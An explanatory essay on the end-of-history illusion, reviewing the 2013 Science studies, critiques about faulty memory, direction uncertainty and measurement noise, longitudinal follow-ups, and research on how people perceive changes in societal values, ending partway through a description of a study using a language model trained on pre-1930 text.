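# The end-of-history illusion and whether people underestimate change in their own values

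## What did the 2013 studies find?

The end-of-history illusion is people's tendency to underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson coined the term in *The End of History Illusion* (*Science*, 2013), after surveying more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68. People of every age remembered changing a good deal over the past ten years and expected to change much less over the next ten. The name alludes to Francis Fukuyama's 1992 book on liberal democracy as the final form of government, according to the online dictionary Word Spy.

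Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson looked for the illusion in personality, preferences and core values. They used "personality" to mean someone's characteristic patterns of behaviour. Preferences are likes and dislikes, such as a favourite food or kind of music. Core values are a person's ideals and principles, including how much security, tradition or pleasure matters to them.

Economists had already described a close relative. Loewenstein, O’Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, defined projection bias as the tendency to exaggerate how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes. On their account people usually know which way their tastes will move, and underestimate how far. Their simplest model is a weighted average. Write u(c, s) for the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in state s (being hungry, say), and s′ for the state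 the person is in now. The satisfaction that the person predicts is then

(1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

where α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the person predicts correctly. At α = 1 the person expects future tastes to be identical to present ones.

Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Among workers who were hungry when they chose and could expect to be hungry at delivery, 78% picked an unhealthy snack. Among those who had just eaten and could expect to have just eaten at delivery, 26% did. Among those who were hungry when they chose but could expect to be full at delivery, 42% did, so they saw that their appetite would shrink but underestimated how much.

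The end-of-history illusion is harder to test because it concerns slower changes, in personality and values as well as tastes. Read and van Leeuwen could observe what people chose when they were full, but nobody in 2012 could observe what participants would be like in 2022. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson therefore needed an indirect way to estimate how much the participants would change.

### The design

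Participants first rated their present selves on a questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to be reporters or predictors. Reporters filled in the same questionnaire as they would have ten years earlier, while predictors filled it in as they thought they would ten years later.

For each person, the researchers took the absolute difference between the present rating and the recalled or predicted one. Someone who recalls moving from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale of extraversion scores 2, and so does someone who recalls moving from 5 to 3. The researchers then averaged each person's differences to measure how much change that person reported or predicted. Rises and falls don't cancel out in this average, but it doesn't show the direction of change.

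The researchers then compared predictors of a given age with reporters ten years older. For example, they compared how much 30-year-olds expected to change between 30 and 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing over those same years of life. There were 41 such pairings, from predictors aged 18 and reporters aged 28 to predictors aged 58 and reporters aged 68. If people both foresee and remember their own change accurately, the two figures should roughly agree.

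That reasoning also assumes that the older group's decade is a fair guide to the younger group's. Each pairing covers the same ages, but in people born ten years apart. Reporters were describing roughly 2001 to 2011, while predictors were describing roughly 2011 to 2021.

Participants in every study but the last came through the website of *Leurs Secrets du Bonheur* ("Their Secrets of Happiness"), a programme on the French channel France 2 that invited viewers to take part in social science research. Quoidbach and colleagues offered them feedback on their well-being rather than money. About 80% were women, but the researchers found the same gap when they analysed men and women separately, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the results. Self-selection is a more general concern with such surveys, because people who seek out a programme about the secrets of happiness may be unusually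 inclined to think about how much they have changed.

### Personality, values and preferences

In the personality study, 7,519 participants took the Ten Item Personality Inventory, a short standard test of five broad traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, emotional stability, openness to experience and extraversion. The researchers used a regression to estimate how the amount of change depended on age and on whether people were looking back (reporters) or ahead (predictors). Predictors expected less change than reporters ten years older recalled, with a regression coefficient of −0.14. Older people reported and predicted less change overall, which fits other research on personality settling with age, but the gap between predictors and reporters did not vary with age.

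Two follow-up surveys tested other explanations for this result. People reporting on their past and people predicting their future might understand a word like "agreeable" differently, so 613 new participants did both tasks. The gap remained. People might also expect to change but leave their ratings the same because they don't know in which direction they will change, so the researchers asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" or would change. Those predicting change again gave lower answers than those reporting it.

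To study core values, the researchers recruited 2,717 people, who rated the importance of ten items from an inventory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The coefficient comparing predictors with reporters was −0.46, by far the largest of the three. The gap narrowed with age but was still −0.34 among the oldest participants, where predictors were 50 and over. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, later used ten values from the same inventory, with a scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") through 0 ("not important") to 7 ("of supreme importance").

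In the preferences study, 7,130 participants named their best friend, their favourite hobby, and their favourite types of music, holiday and food. They said whether each had been different ten years ago or would be different in ten years, and the researchers counted the "different" answers. The coefficient was −0.19 overall and −0.08 among the oldest participants.

According to the paper's supplement, the −0.19 comes from answers on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which the researchers collapsed into two categories for clarity. On the original scale, the coefficient was −0.06, which is still statistically significant in a sample this large but about a third of the size.

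If these are standardised coefficients, as the paper's notation suggests, the two groups' averages differ by about 0.3 standard deviations for personality, 0.9 for values and 0.4 for preferences. Psychologists would usually call the difference in values large and the other two small.

### Could the reporters have misremembered?

These findings depend on the reporters' memories. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, reporters and predictors will differ even when every prediction is right. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, made this point on the British Psychological Society's website within two weeks of the studies' publication. Ideally, he wrote, the researchers would have collected predictions and then gone back to the same people later. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, raised the same complaint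 in a psychology journal. They said a good check would need three waves of ratings about ten years apart, so that researchers could compare the memories and predictions from the middle wave with the ratings people gave in the first and last waves.

Two studies give reason to distrust people's reports of their past selves. In *From chump to champ*, Anne Wilson and Ross (2001) found that people criticize their distant past selves, which helps them think well of their present ones, even when ratings made at the time showed no improvement. Harris and Busseri found something similar in an American survey. Looking back about ten years, participants rated their lives at that time 7.45 out of 10 on average, but in the earlier wave they had rated them 7.91.

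Guo and Spina suspect that Westerners in particular overestimate their past change. They gave the values questionnaire to British students and to Chinese students in Macau. Both groups predicted nearly the same amount of change over the next ten years, 1.09 points for the British and 1.10 for the Chinese, but the British recalled 1.61 points of past change and the Chinese only 1.18. Most of the students were around twenty, so they were recalling themselves as children, and the result may not hold for people of fifty.

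Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson anticipated the objection and made two replies. One relied on Midlife in the United States (MIDUS), a survey that measured the personalities of the same 3,808 American adults in 1995–1996 and again in 2004–2006. MIDUS used a different personality test, so the researchers could not compare scores directly. Instead, they compared intraclass correlations, which measure how closely two sets of ratings agree. The correlation is 1 when everyone's two ratings match exactly, and it falls as people's ratings change or their positions relative to one another shift.

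The correlation between personality scores in the two waves of MIDUS was 0.52. Among the French participants, present personality correlated at 0.51 with recalled past personality and at 0.65 with predicted future personality. Those who looked back therefore recalled about as much change as the Americans in MIDUS had actually shown, while those who looked ahead predicted less.

This is real evidence, but it is weaker than the closeness of 0.51 and 0.52 suggests. The comparison crosses two questionnaires, two countries and different years. Measurement noise also lowers the American figure, because people who take a test twice, nine years apart, will answer somewhat differently even if they haven't changed. Some of the "actual" change is therefore noise, and reporters who match it may be recalling too much change. The 2013 paper concludes only that errors of prediction explain the gap "at least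 in part". More recently, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) compared Americans' beliefs with panel data, and suggests that the public underrates how much personality changes over a lifetime compared with other characteristics.

The other reply was the preferences study, because people may well forget how extraverted they used to be but are unlikely to forget who their best friend was. If people of all ages remember having had a different best friend ten years ago, but expect to have the same one ten years from now, they probably lose friends more often than they expect to. That is more likely than that they kept their friends and only imagine having replaced them.

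The argument that people can accurately recall their past preferences seems intuitively good for best friends. It is weaker for a favourite type of food or holiday, and Jarrett noted that the researchers cited no data on how well people remember such things. The researchers also dropped a question about favourite films after more than 200 people left it blank, which they took as a sign that people struggle to recall their favourite film of a decade ago. The published coefficient pools the five remaining items, so readers cannot tell how much of it comes from the question about best friends.

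The values study had neither check. The paper contains no panel data on values, and people don't remember how much they cared about tradition ten years ago the way they remember a friend's name. So the largest gap in the paper is also the one least protected against faulty memory. The study shows that people remember more change in their values than they predict, but not how much of the difference is a mistake about the future. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson accepted the general limitation, listing their own 2013 paper among the studies that had relied on retrospective reports instead of measuring change directly.

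### The concert tickets

In the last study, the researchers tried to show that the illusion costs people money. They recruited 170 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some named their current favourite band and the most they would pay today for a ticket to see it in ten years. Others named their favourite band of ten years ago and the most they would pay to see it in the coming week. The average was $129 for the current favourite and $80 for the old one, a difference of 61%, and the difference did not vary with age. They concluded that people overpay for future chances to indulge a present taste. Tierney (2013), reporting on the research for the *New York Times* in *Why You Won't Be the Person You Expect to Be*, wrote that people knew Creed had lost some of its appeal but apparently expected Coldplay to remain appealing.

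Jarrett was right to think the comparison unfair. Someone who has followed a band for ten years knows whether the later albums were any good, and may have already seen it live several times. Someone naming a current favourite doesn't yet know how the later albums will turn out, and can reasonably hope they will be good. Either person could set a price without misjudging their own tastes. On the other hand, people usually pay less for a pleasure they must wait ten years for, which should have lowered the $129 figure. The study can't separate these influences, and it is by far the smallest of the set.

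### Why would people make this mistake?

Quoidbach and his colleagues say that their data cannot settle what causes the illusion, but they propose two explanations. The first is that people are satisfied with who they are. Most people think their personalities are attractive, their values admirable and their preferences wise, so they have little reason to think about changing. The second is that people like to believe they know themselves, and the prospect of change threatens that belief. Quoidbach told Tierney that recognising how transient our values are might lead us "to doubt every decision".

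The other explanation is that people mistake what is hard to imagine for what is unlikely. Picturing a future self is usually harder than remembering an old one, because a person has to make it up rather than reassemble something that existed. Psychologists have long known that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind, so someone who cannot picture having different values may conclude that their values will not change. Dan McAdams, a psychologist at Northwestern University who studies the stories people tell about their lives, told Tierney that his daughter, at four, refused to accept that the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles might one day not be her favourite thing. In her twenties, she told him that part of her had suspected he was right, but she could not imagine what would replace them.

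Jarrett found it hard to reconcile the self-satisfaction explanation with the self-doubt and pessimism that trouble so many people. Guo and Spina tested a version of this explanation by measuring how far their students rated themselves above a typical member of a group. These scores did not explain why the British students recalled more change than they predicted while the Chinese students did not. How distant students felt from their past selves partly explained the difference. Because these results concern a difference between cultures, self-satisfaction could still play a role within a single culture.

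The two explanations differ on whether people should also underestimate change in somebody else. Being satisfied with oneself is no reason to expect a neighbour to stay the same, but a neighbour's future values are at least as hard to imagine as one's own. Jarrett asked in 2013 what people would predict about others, or about human culture in general, but the *Science* paper has no data on either.

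## Do people really predict too little change?

Faulty memory could create a gap between reporters and predictors even if no one misjudged the future. Within days of the paper's publication, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg pointed out another source of such a gap, which would produce one even if everyone's memory were perfect. He called the problem "a somewhat subtle mistake, but a bad mistake".

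### Change in an unknown direction

Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 4 and knows that in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 3 or 5. A researcher asks her to predict that rating with a single number. If a two-point miss is more than twice as bad as a one-point miss, her best answer is 4, which will be off by one point either way. An answer of 3 or 5 would be exactly right half the time and off by two points the other half. The researcher compares her prediction of 4 with her present rating and records a predicted change of zero. But in ten years her rating will have moved by one point, and if she remembers her old rating correctly, she will report a change of one.

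A survey full of such people would show a gap of a whole point between reporters and predictors, although nobody had made a mistake about the past or the future. In symbols, let c be the present rating and F the future rating, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. Then

predicted change = |E(F) − c|

recalled change = E|F − c|

The recalled change is never smaller than the predicted change, and the two are equal only when the person can be sure of the direction. If the woman's current rating of 4 has a three in four chance of rising to 5 and a one in four chance of falling to 3, her average future rating is 4.5. She therefore predicts a change of half a point, but will later report a change of one point.

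The same problem affects the preferences study, which was the one best protected against faulty memory. If someone has a 40% chance of replacing each of five favourites over the next decade, "the same" is the best answer to every question, yet on average two of the five will change. As Big Think explained in a summary of Ellenberg's argument, a person can expect to change a lot and still predict no change on all five questions without any bias. Collapsing the four-point scale probably made this worse, because people who leaned only slightly towards "the same" then counted as predicting no change. That may be why the coefficient was so much larger on the collapsed scale.

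*Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013), a post on a blog about statistics for psychologists, judged Ellenberg's criticism valid and reported that commenters on Ellenberg's blog had reanalysed the raw data. They found that the illusion largely disappeared, though they could check only some of the datasets. Blog comments deserve less weight than a published reanalysis, but the arithmetic behind Ellenberg's criticism doesn't depend on them.

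Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection with their follow-up on how much people would "change as a person". People answered with an amount of change rather than a position on a scale, so the woman in the example could truthfully say that she expects to change. The gap remained, with a coefficient of −0.74.

This is a good reply, and it makes it hard to believe that uncertainty about direction explains the whole gap. But Jarrett thought it did not fully solve the problem. People might answer the general question by picturing their most likely future self and judging how different that person seems, which would bring the problem back. The question also depends heavily on memory.

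The 2013 paper had no such follow-up for values, but Guo and Spina later asked their students directly how much their values had changed over the last ten years or would change over the next ten, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). British students gave an average of 5.10 for the past and 3.83 for the future, while Chinese students gave 4.68 and 4.67. The British students therefore still showed a gap in values when the question didn't require them to name a direction, but the Chinese students showed none.

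The Chinese result is also hard to explain with Ellenberg's argument. Uncertainty about the direction of change should lower anyone's predictions for individual values, yet the Chinese students predicted almost as much change on the ten separate values as they recalled. Perhaps they felt sure how their values would change, or recalled less change than had taken place.

### Measurement noise

Longitudinal studies question the same people at two or more times, so they don't have to rely on memory. But measurement noise affects them, as it affected the American ratings in the 2013 memory check.

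Suppose that someone's values do not change at all, but that each rating carries an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of √2 · s. The average size of a normally distributed difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so

average absolute difference = √2 · s · √(2/π) = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

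If s, the standard deviation of the random error in each rating, is half a point, a person who hasn't changed will appear to have changed by 0.56 points on average. This figure comes from standard statistics, not from a study of the illusion, but it matters when interpreting those studies.

Noise of this kind inflates measured change when people give their ratings months or years apart, as they do in studies of actual change. It therefore makes both predicted and recalled change look too small by comparison. It has much less effect on the comparison between predicted and recalled change, because for each of these people give both ratings in one sitting. It has no systematic effect on average directional change, because upward and downward errors cancel out.

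Ellenberg's objection applies to longitudinal studies too. The woman who sensibly predicts 4 will still be off by a point when the researchers come back, however good their records are. For two reasons, then, a longitudinal study that compares predicted with actual absolute change can find that people predicted too little, even if they predicted as well as anyone could.

### Students who made predictions and were tested later

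*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 American college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. Participants rated their personalities and the importance of ten Schwartz values, and predicted how they would answer next time. At the end they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first answers. The graduating students also took a ten-question general knowledge quiz each time and estimated their scores.

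Averaged over all the measures, participants predicted slightly less change than they later recalled (d = −0.18) and much less than their ratings showed (d = −0.72). Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Participants also recalled less change than their ratings showed (d = −0.51). Taken at face value, this suggests that people also underestimate their past change, the opposite of what critics of the 2013 paper suspected.

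I would not take it at face value, some readers may say, and the paper itself contains a reason for caution.

 

A footnote reports that a separate sample was tested twice, two weeks apart. Scores correlated at 0.795 on a five-question personality test and at 0.923 on a ten-question one. Few people's personalities change much in two weeks, so noise presumably explains most of the gap between these correlations and 1. By the formula above, that much noise would make an unchanged person appear to move by about 0.5 standard deviations on the shorter test and 0.3 on the longer one. The general pattern of underestimation appeared on every measure except the ten-question test, which is the more reliable of the two and the one Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson used in 2013. One exception is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if noise accounted for a good part of the result.

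The quiz has the same weakness, even though its scores are objective. Someone with a 50% chance of getting each question right would get two scores that differ by about 1.8 points on average, without having learned or forgotten anything.

The directional results are harder to explain away. Molouki and colleagues treated increases as improvements because a separate group of 100 people said they would welcome increases in all five personality traits and in nine of the ten values. For values, an "improvement" therefore means caring more about something, and a "decline" means caring less. Participants predicted more improvement than occurred (d = 0.22), but their memories of past improvement were about right on average.

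On most measures, about half the participants improved and half declined. In the year-long study, students whose personality scores fell had predicted an average gain of 3.62 points on a 100-point scale but lost 12.25. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 7.73 and gained 13.07. Predictions were off by about three times as much among the students whose scores fell. The same pattern held for values in both groups of students, and Molouki and colleagues conclude that people mainly fail to foresee declines.

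Part of that asymmetry comes from sorting people by what happened to them. If everyone predicts a small improvement and half of them then unforeseeably decline, the decliners will always have made larger errors. But sorting doesn't explain the optimism of the students as a group, who predicted a gain of about 5.7 points and gained about 0.3.

*Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020) found a similar optimism about values. In the first of its four studies, 124 British undergraduates rated the past, present and future importance of various values to them. Students expected to care more about equality and helpfulness, and those who rated wealth and power expected to care more about those too. Other research finds that when one of these sets of values becomes more important to people, the other usually becomes less important. The study had no later ratings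 to compare with these predictions, but if the usual pattern held, the students can't all have been right.

The same study gives mixed support to the idea that people think their values have stopped changing. Students expected growth in values such as equality to slow, but not growth in values such as wealth. The questionnaire didn't specify how far back or ahead to look, so the two periods may have differed in length.

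Expectations about personality also vary by trait. Gutral, Cypryańska and Nezlek (2022), in *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, asked 140 students about either the past ten years or the next ten. Those looking back remembered becoming more open and extraverted, while those looking ahead expected little further change in either trait. For being "dependable, self-disciplined", those looking back remembered a gain of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale, while those looking ahead expected a gain of 1.06. These expectations match the changes longitudinal studies have found at that age reasonably well.

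### The dispute over life satisfaction

MIDUS, the American panel used for the 2013 paper's memory check, also asked people to rate their lives from 0 to 10 and to predict their rating in ten years. Harris and Busseri compared the predictions 2,390 adults made in the second wave with the ratings they gave about nine years later. Judged by the size of the change, regardless of direction, 36% had expected too little, 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. Harris and Busseri concluded that, contrary to the illusion, most people were either accurate or expected too much change.

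That is true, but 74% were either accurate or expected too little change. Among those who were wrong, more expected too little than too much.

Quoidbach and colleagues reanalysed the panel in 2020 and found that people had, on average, predicted too little absolute change. They accused Harris and Busseri of confusing a stable average with stable individuals, and compared the panel to the elevators in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly varies although each one is constantly moving. Busseri and Harris replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020) that it also matters whether an elevator is going up or down. People in their own sample had also predicted too little absolute change, an average of 0.82 points compared with the 0.97 they experienced. But when Busseri and Harris took the direction of change into account, they found that people had expected too much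 improvement, by 0.26 points.

These results are compatible, as ten imaginary people can show:

| Number of people | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 |

Three summaries of the same ten people measure different things. Six of the ten were accurate or expected too much change, as Harris and Busseri would say. As a group, they predicted an average absolute change of 0.2 points but experienced 0.4, so they expected too little change, as Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson would say. When the direction of change is counted, they predicted an average rise of 0.2 points but experienced a fall of 0.2, so they expected too much improvement.

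In the real panel, the direction of the error depended on age. People in their thirties, forties and fifties tended to expect too much improvement, those in their sixties were accurate, and those in their seventies expected too much decline. When change was measured regardless of direction, people in their sixties underestimated it the most, by 0.27 points, and those in their thirties did not underestimate it.

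Noise in the ratings could explain the overall shortfall of 0.15 points. On a rough calculation that treats the changes as normally distributed, an error of about half a point in each rating would raise the average from 0.82 to 0.97, and answers to a single question in whole numbers could easily be that imprecise. Uncertainty about direction would widen the gap further, since few people can know whether the next ten years will bring a happy marriage or a serious illness. So although people's lives in the panel changed more than they predicted, this doesn't show that they could have predicted better. Younger people's excess optimism is better evidence of a real mistake.

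It is also unclear how far findings about life satisfaction apply to values. Harris and Busseri suggest that people may think of satisfaction as more changeable than character. Only one of these longitudinal studies, by Molouki and colleagues, tested predictions about values, and it followed young adults for at most a year.

### Repeats of the gap between past and future

Several other studies have found that people recall more change than they predict, but these studies lack the later ratings needed to test whether the predictions were wrong. In Guo and Spina's study of personality, for example, British students recalled an average change of 1.75 points on a seven-point scale and predicted 1.05, while Chinese students recalled 1.20 and predicted 1.17. The two groups differed much more in recalled change than in predicted change.

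Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura analyzed data from about 5,000 middle-aged people and found that both Japanese and Americans recalled more change than they predicted in life satisfaction, family relationships and work (Young, 2021, *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change*). The gap was larger among Americans, as it was in a second survey, on personality, of 794 Japanese and 815 Americans (Haas and Omura, *Understanding Personality and Dynamic Life Stories Through a Cultural Lens*).

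Americans with higher self-esteem tended to show a larger gap, and people who felt they knew themselves well tended to predict less change. Both results fit the motives Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson proposed, although correlations can't establish a cause. Americans also viewed their past selves more negatively than the Japanese did, so the larger American gap may come as much from memory as from prediction.

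In 2016, Van Ryzin reported evidence of the illusion in the work motivations of public service professionals. The same year, Renoult and colleagues asked adults to predict their own and other people's future preferences, in a paper titled *You'll change more than I will*. If people expect others to change more than themselves, that favours self-satisfaction over difficulty imagining change as the explanation. According to Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, both papers relied on retrospective or peer reports.

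Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2013 design between 2023 and 2026. The 2026 study by Wright and colleagues has far better data on actual change, from panels covering 166,971 people in four countries. Their personalities changed about as much as their life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. But the 887 Americans who underestimated this change were judging how the average person changes between the ages of 15 and 90, and someone could be wrong about that and still predict their own future quite well.

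## Do people also misjudge how a society's values will change?

The 2013 studies asked individuals about change in themselves over ten years. A society's values can change even if none of its members change theirs, so even if every participant had underestimated their own future change, that would not show that people underestimate change in their society's values.

A society's values can change even if no individual's do, usually through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Imagine 100 adults, in five generations of twenty, who either support or oppose some law. Over twelve years the oldest generation dies, another twenty people come of age, and nobody changes their mind.

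| Generation | Supporters now | Supporters twelve years later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oldest | 4 of 20 | (all have died) |
| Second oldest | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Middle | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Second youngest | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Youngest | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Newly adult | (still children) | 18 of 20 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 64 of 100 |

Support rises from 50% to 64%. Everyone who survived and had predicted "I won't change my mind" was right, but anyone who inferred that the country wouldn't change was off by 14 points. If the population stays the same size, then

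change in the average = (1 − r) · d + r · (n − o)

where r is the share of people replaced, d is the average directional change among those who remain, n is the average among the newcomers and o is the average among those who died. In the example this is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14.

Individuals can also change without moving the average. If 100 people were evenly split on an issue and ten supporters and ten opponents swapped sides, a fifth of them would have changed their minds, but support would still be 50%. The 2013 studies measured absolute change, which would count all twenty people, while d would be zero.

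### How much do adults change their attitudes?

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, wanted to know how far such shifts come from adults changing their minds. They compared two models of how a person answers the same question repeatedly. In the "active updating" model, each answer builds on the last one:

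y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Here y(t) is the answer at time t, and v(t) is whatever has newly influenced the person. In the "settled dispositions" model, each answer departs temporarily from a fixed tendency U, which the person acquired earlier in life:

y(t) = U + v(t)

Researchers can tell these models apart by questioning the same people three times. Suppose a man answers 2 on a five-point scale and then answers 4 two years later. If he has updated his view, the best guess for his third answer is 4. If his disposition is settled, the best guess is about 3, because both earlier answers are imprecise readings of that disposition.

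Kiley and Vaisey applied this reasoning to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour that Americans answered in panels between 2006 and 2014. Settled dispositions fitted the answers better, and most of the apparent change was temporary or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger adults, on high-profile issues, and in public behaviour such as going to church.

Later work mostly agrees. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* reports that the field generally finds low rates of lasting change in adulthood, though it allows that people sometimes shift substantially. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which draws on six long-running panels, points out that the evidence for stability comes from short panels, and that longer ones have found changes after major life transitions.

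If core values behave like these attitudes, the people in the 2013 study who predicted their future values may have been nearly right to expect little change, and those who reported their past values may have overestimated how much they had changed. This possibility is a serious problem for the claim that people underestimate change in their own values, but it doesn't refute it. Each person in the General Social Survey panels answered over only four years, and opinions about working mothers are not ratings of how much security or tradition matters. People who change only a little can also underestimate that change by expecting even less.

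People seem to be wrong about who changes. Klein and Stavrova (2023), in *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, followed 16,238 people in the United States and the Netherlands for up to 13 years. Those with extreme political attitudes changed more than moderates did, usually by becoming less extreme, but members of the public who were surveyed expected extremists to be more stubborn. Random variation in people's answers would produce some of this moderation, since a person at the end of a scale can only move inwards.

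### Expecting other people to come round

The most direct evidence on how people expect others' views to change comes from *The Belief in a Favorable Future* (Rogers, Moore and Norton, 2017). The researchers asked 254 Americans for their views on nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and for their predictions of how opinion would move, in most cases over the next 20 years. Depending on the topic, 64% to 91% predicted a shift towards their own view, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among people who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91% thought more Americans would come to agree. Among those who wanted it to be harder, 47% expected the country to move away from their view.

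In a second study, of 602 people, supporters of Donald Trump estimated that 49% of the survey's participants supported him and that 57% would a year later. His detractors estimated 37% and 29%. Both groups were estimating the same figures, so at least one group must have been wrong each time, and the gap between them grew from 12 points for the present to 28 points for the future. In a third study, of 824 people in four countries, 62% expected most of their fellow citizens to share their political leaning in 20 years, compared with about 33% expected by chance, although the Dutch results did not differ reliably from chance.

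Rogers and colleagues think people expect others to adopt their views in time because they take those views to be accurate. To test the idea, they asked 277 people to write about why a sensible person might prefer a particular type of phone, either the writer's own or the rival. Writing about their own type made the preference seem more objective, and 85% of that group predicted that their type would be the more popular in five years, compared with 70% of the other group. If moral convictions work in the same way, people who regard theirs as plain fact should be especially confident that others will come to share them.

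This belief differs from the end-of-history illusion, so the illusion cannot simply be extended from individuals to societies. Participants expected public opinion to change, often a good deal, but they failed to expect change in a direction they would dislike. A person could hold both beliefs, expecting their own views to stay the same while other people's views move closer to them, but Rogers and colleagues did not ask participants how their own views would change.

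They also suggest that such confidence makes people complacent. In 2014 the Democratic Governors Association emailed 660,542 addresses to raise money for a candidate in Florida. The half of the emails that cited a poll with Democrats ahead brought in 145 donations, and the half that cited a poll with them behind brought in 196. The difference is real, but the emails varied the candidate's reported standing in the polls, and donors may respond to a close race without any view about where public opinion is heading.

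### Mistakes about how values have already changed

Researchers can't yet check predictions about 2045, but they can check beliefs about the past against old polls. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Jason Dana did this in 2022, and Mastroianni describes the work in *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, on his blog Experimental History. They showed 943 Americans 20 questions each, chosen at random from a set of 51 polling questions, and asked what percentage of the public had given a certain answer in the earliest and latest available years. The average guess of the change was wrong on 49 of the 51 questions. People overestimated the change on 57% of the questions, underestimated it on 20%, and got the direction wrong on another 20%.

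Wishful thinking explained little of these errors, because people on both sides of an issue made much the same ones. They seemed to rely on a stereotype of a very conservative past, and so overestimated how far opinion had moved in a liberal direction. Interracial marriage was an exception, as participants underestimated how much opinion had changed. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone who was Black, Hispanic or Asian. The figure has since fallen below 10%.

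Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2025) think in *The accuracy of gist* that this makes the public look more ignorant than it is. They reanalysed Mastroianni and Dana's data together with two other datasets, 2,236 people in all, and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.72 between perceived and actual change. Among people who thought an opinion had changed, 70% had the direction right. Both accounts can be true, because people can know which attitudes changed most and still exaggerate the changes. If everyone believed that each change was exactly twice its real size, the correlation would still be perfect.

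Mastroianni and Dana's results concern the past, so they do not directly support the end-of-history illusion. If anything, they strengthen the objection about faulty memory, since people exaggerated most of the past changes they were asked about. Vartanova and colleagues also warn that forecasting social change differs from perceiving it and is much harder.

Another mistake about the past is the belief that people have become less moral. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023), whose second author also co-wrote the 2013 paper, examines 177 survey questions that pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most respondents said that morality had declined. But in other surveys, 4.5 million people answered questions about how their contemporaries behaved, such as whether a stranger had mugged them, and the answers hardly changed between 1965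 and 2020. Mastroianni and Gilbert conclude that the decline is an illusion, and suggest that it arises because people hear mostly bad news about strangers today while their bad memories of the past fade.

People blame part of the supposed moral decline on younger generations replacing older ones. In a study of 319 Americans, those who perceived more decline tended to believe both that individuals had become less kind and honest between 2005 and 2020 and that worse people had replaced better ones. Participants in another study, of 283 people, said the individuals they knew personally had improved.

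The evidence that morality held steady is weaker than the evidence that people think it fell. Mastroianni and Gilbert report that the year of a survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in answers on average. The blogger Scott Alexander objected, in Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, that such a small percentage can hide a large trend. The share of Americans who say that most people can be trusted fell from about 45% to 30% over some fifty years, yet the year explains only 0.8% of the variation. The arithmetic supports his objection, because most variation in yes-or-no answers is between people questioned in the same year, and a steady fall of 15 points would account for only about 0.8% of the total.

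Mastroianni and Gilbert's claim that perceptions of decline have been constant for 70 years is also uncertain. Just the Social Facts' *Bad to worse?* (2026) notes that their 177 items include more than 70 different questions, and that their model of the trend does not account for these differences. Satisfaction with the country's "morals and ethics", which pollsters measured repeatedly with the same wording, clearly fell.

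Whoever is right, this illusion is independent of the end-of-history illusion. It concerns how well other people behaved in the past. Someone who believes that neighbours were kinder in 1970 could hold any opinion about what people will value in 2070.

### Talking to a model from 1930

If people misjudge the past, learning more about it might correct them, and might also make them less sure of their own values. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., 2026) tested the first possibility and collected some evidence on the second. The researchers randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to chat with either Talkie, a language model trained only on English text published before 1930, or GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI. Participants also had to predict their model's judgments, and the reasons for them, in situations such as a married woman taking a job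 when her husband could support the household.

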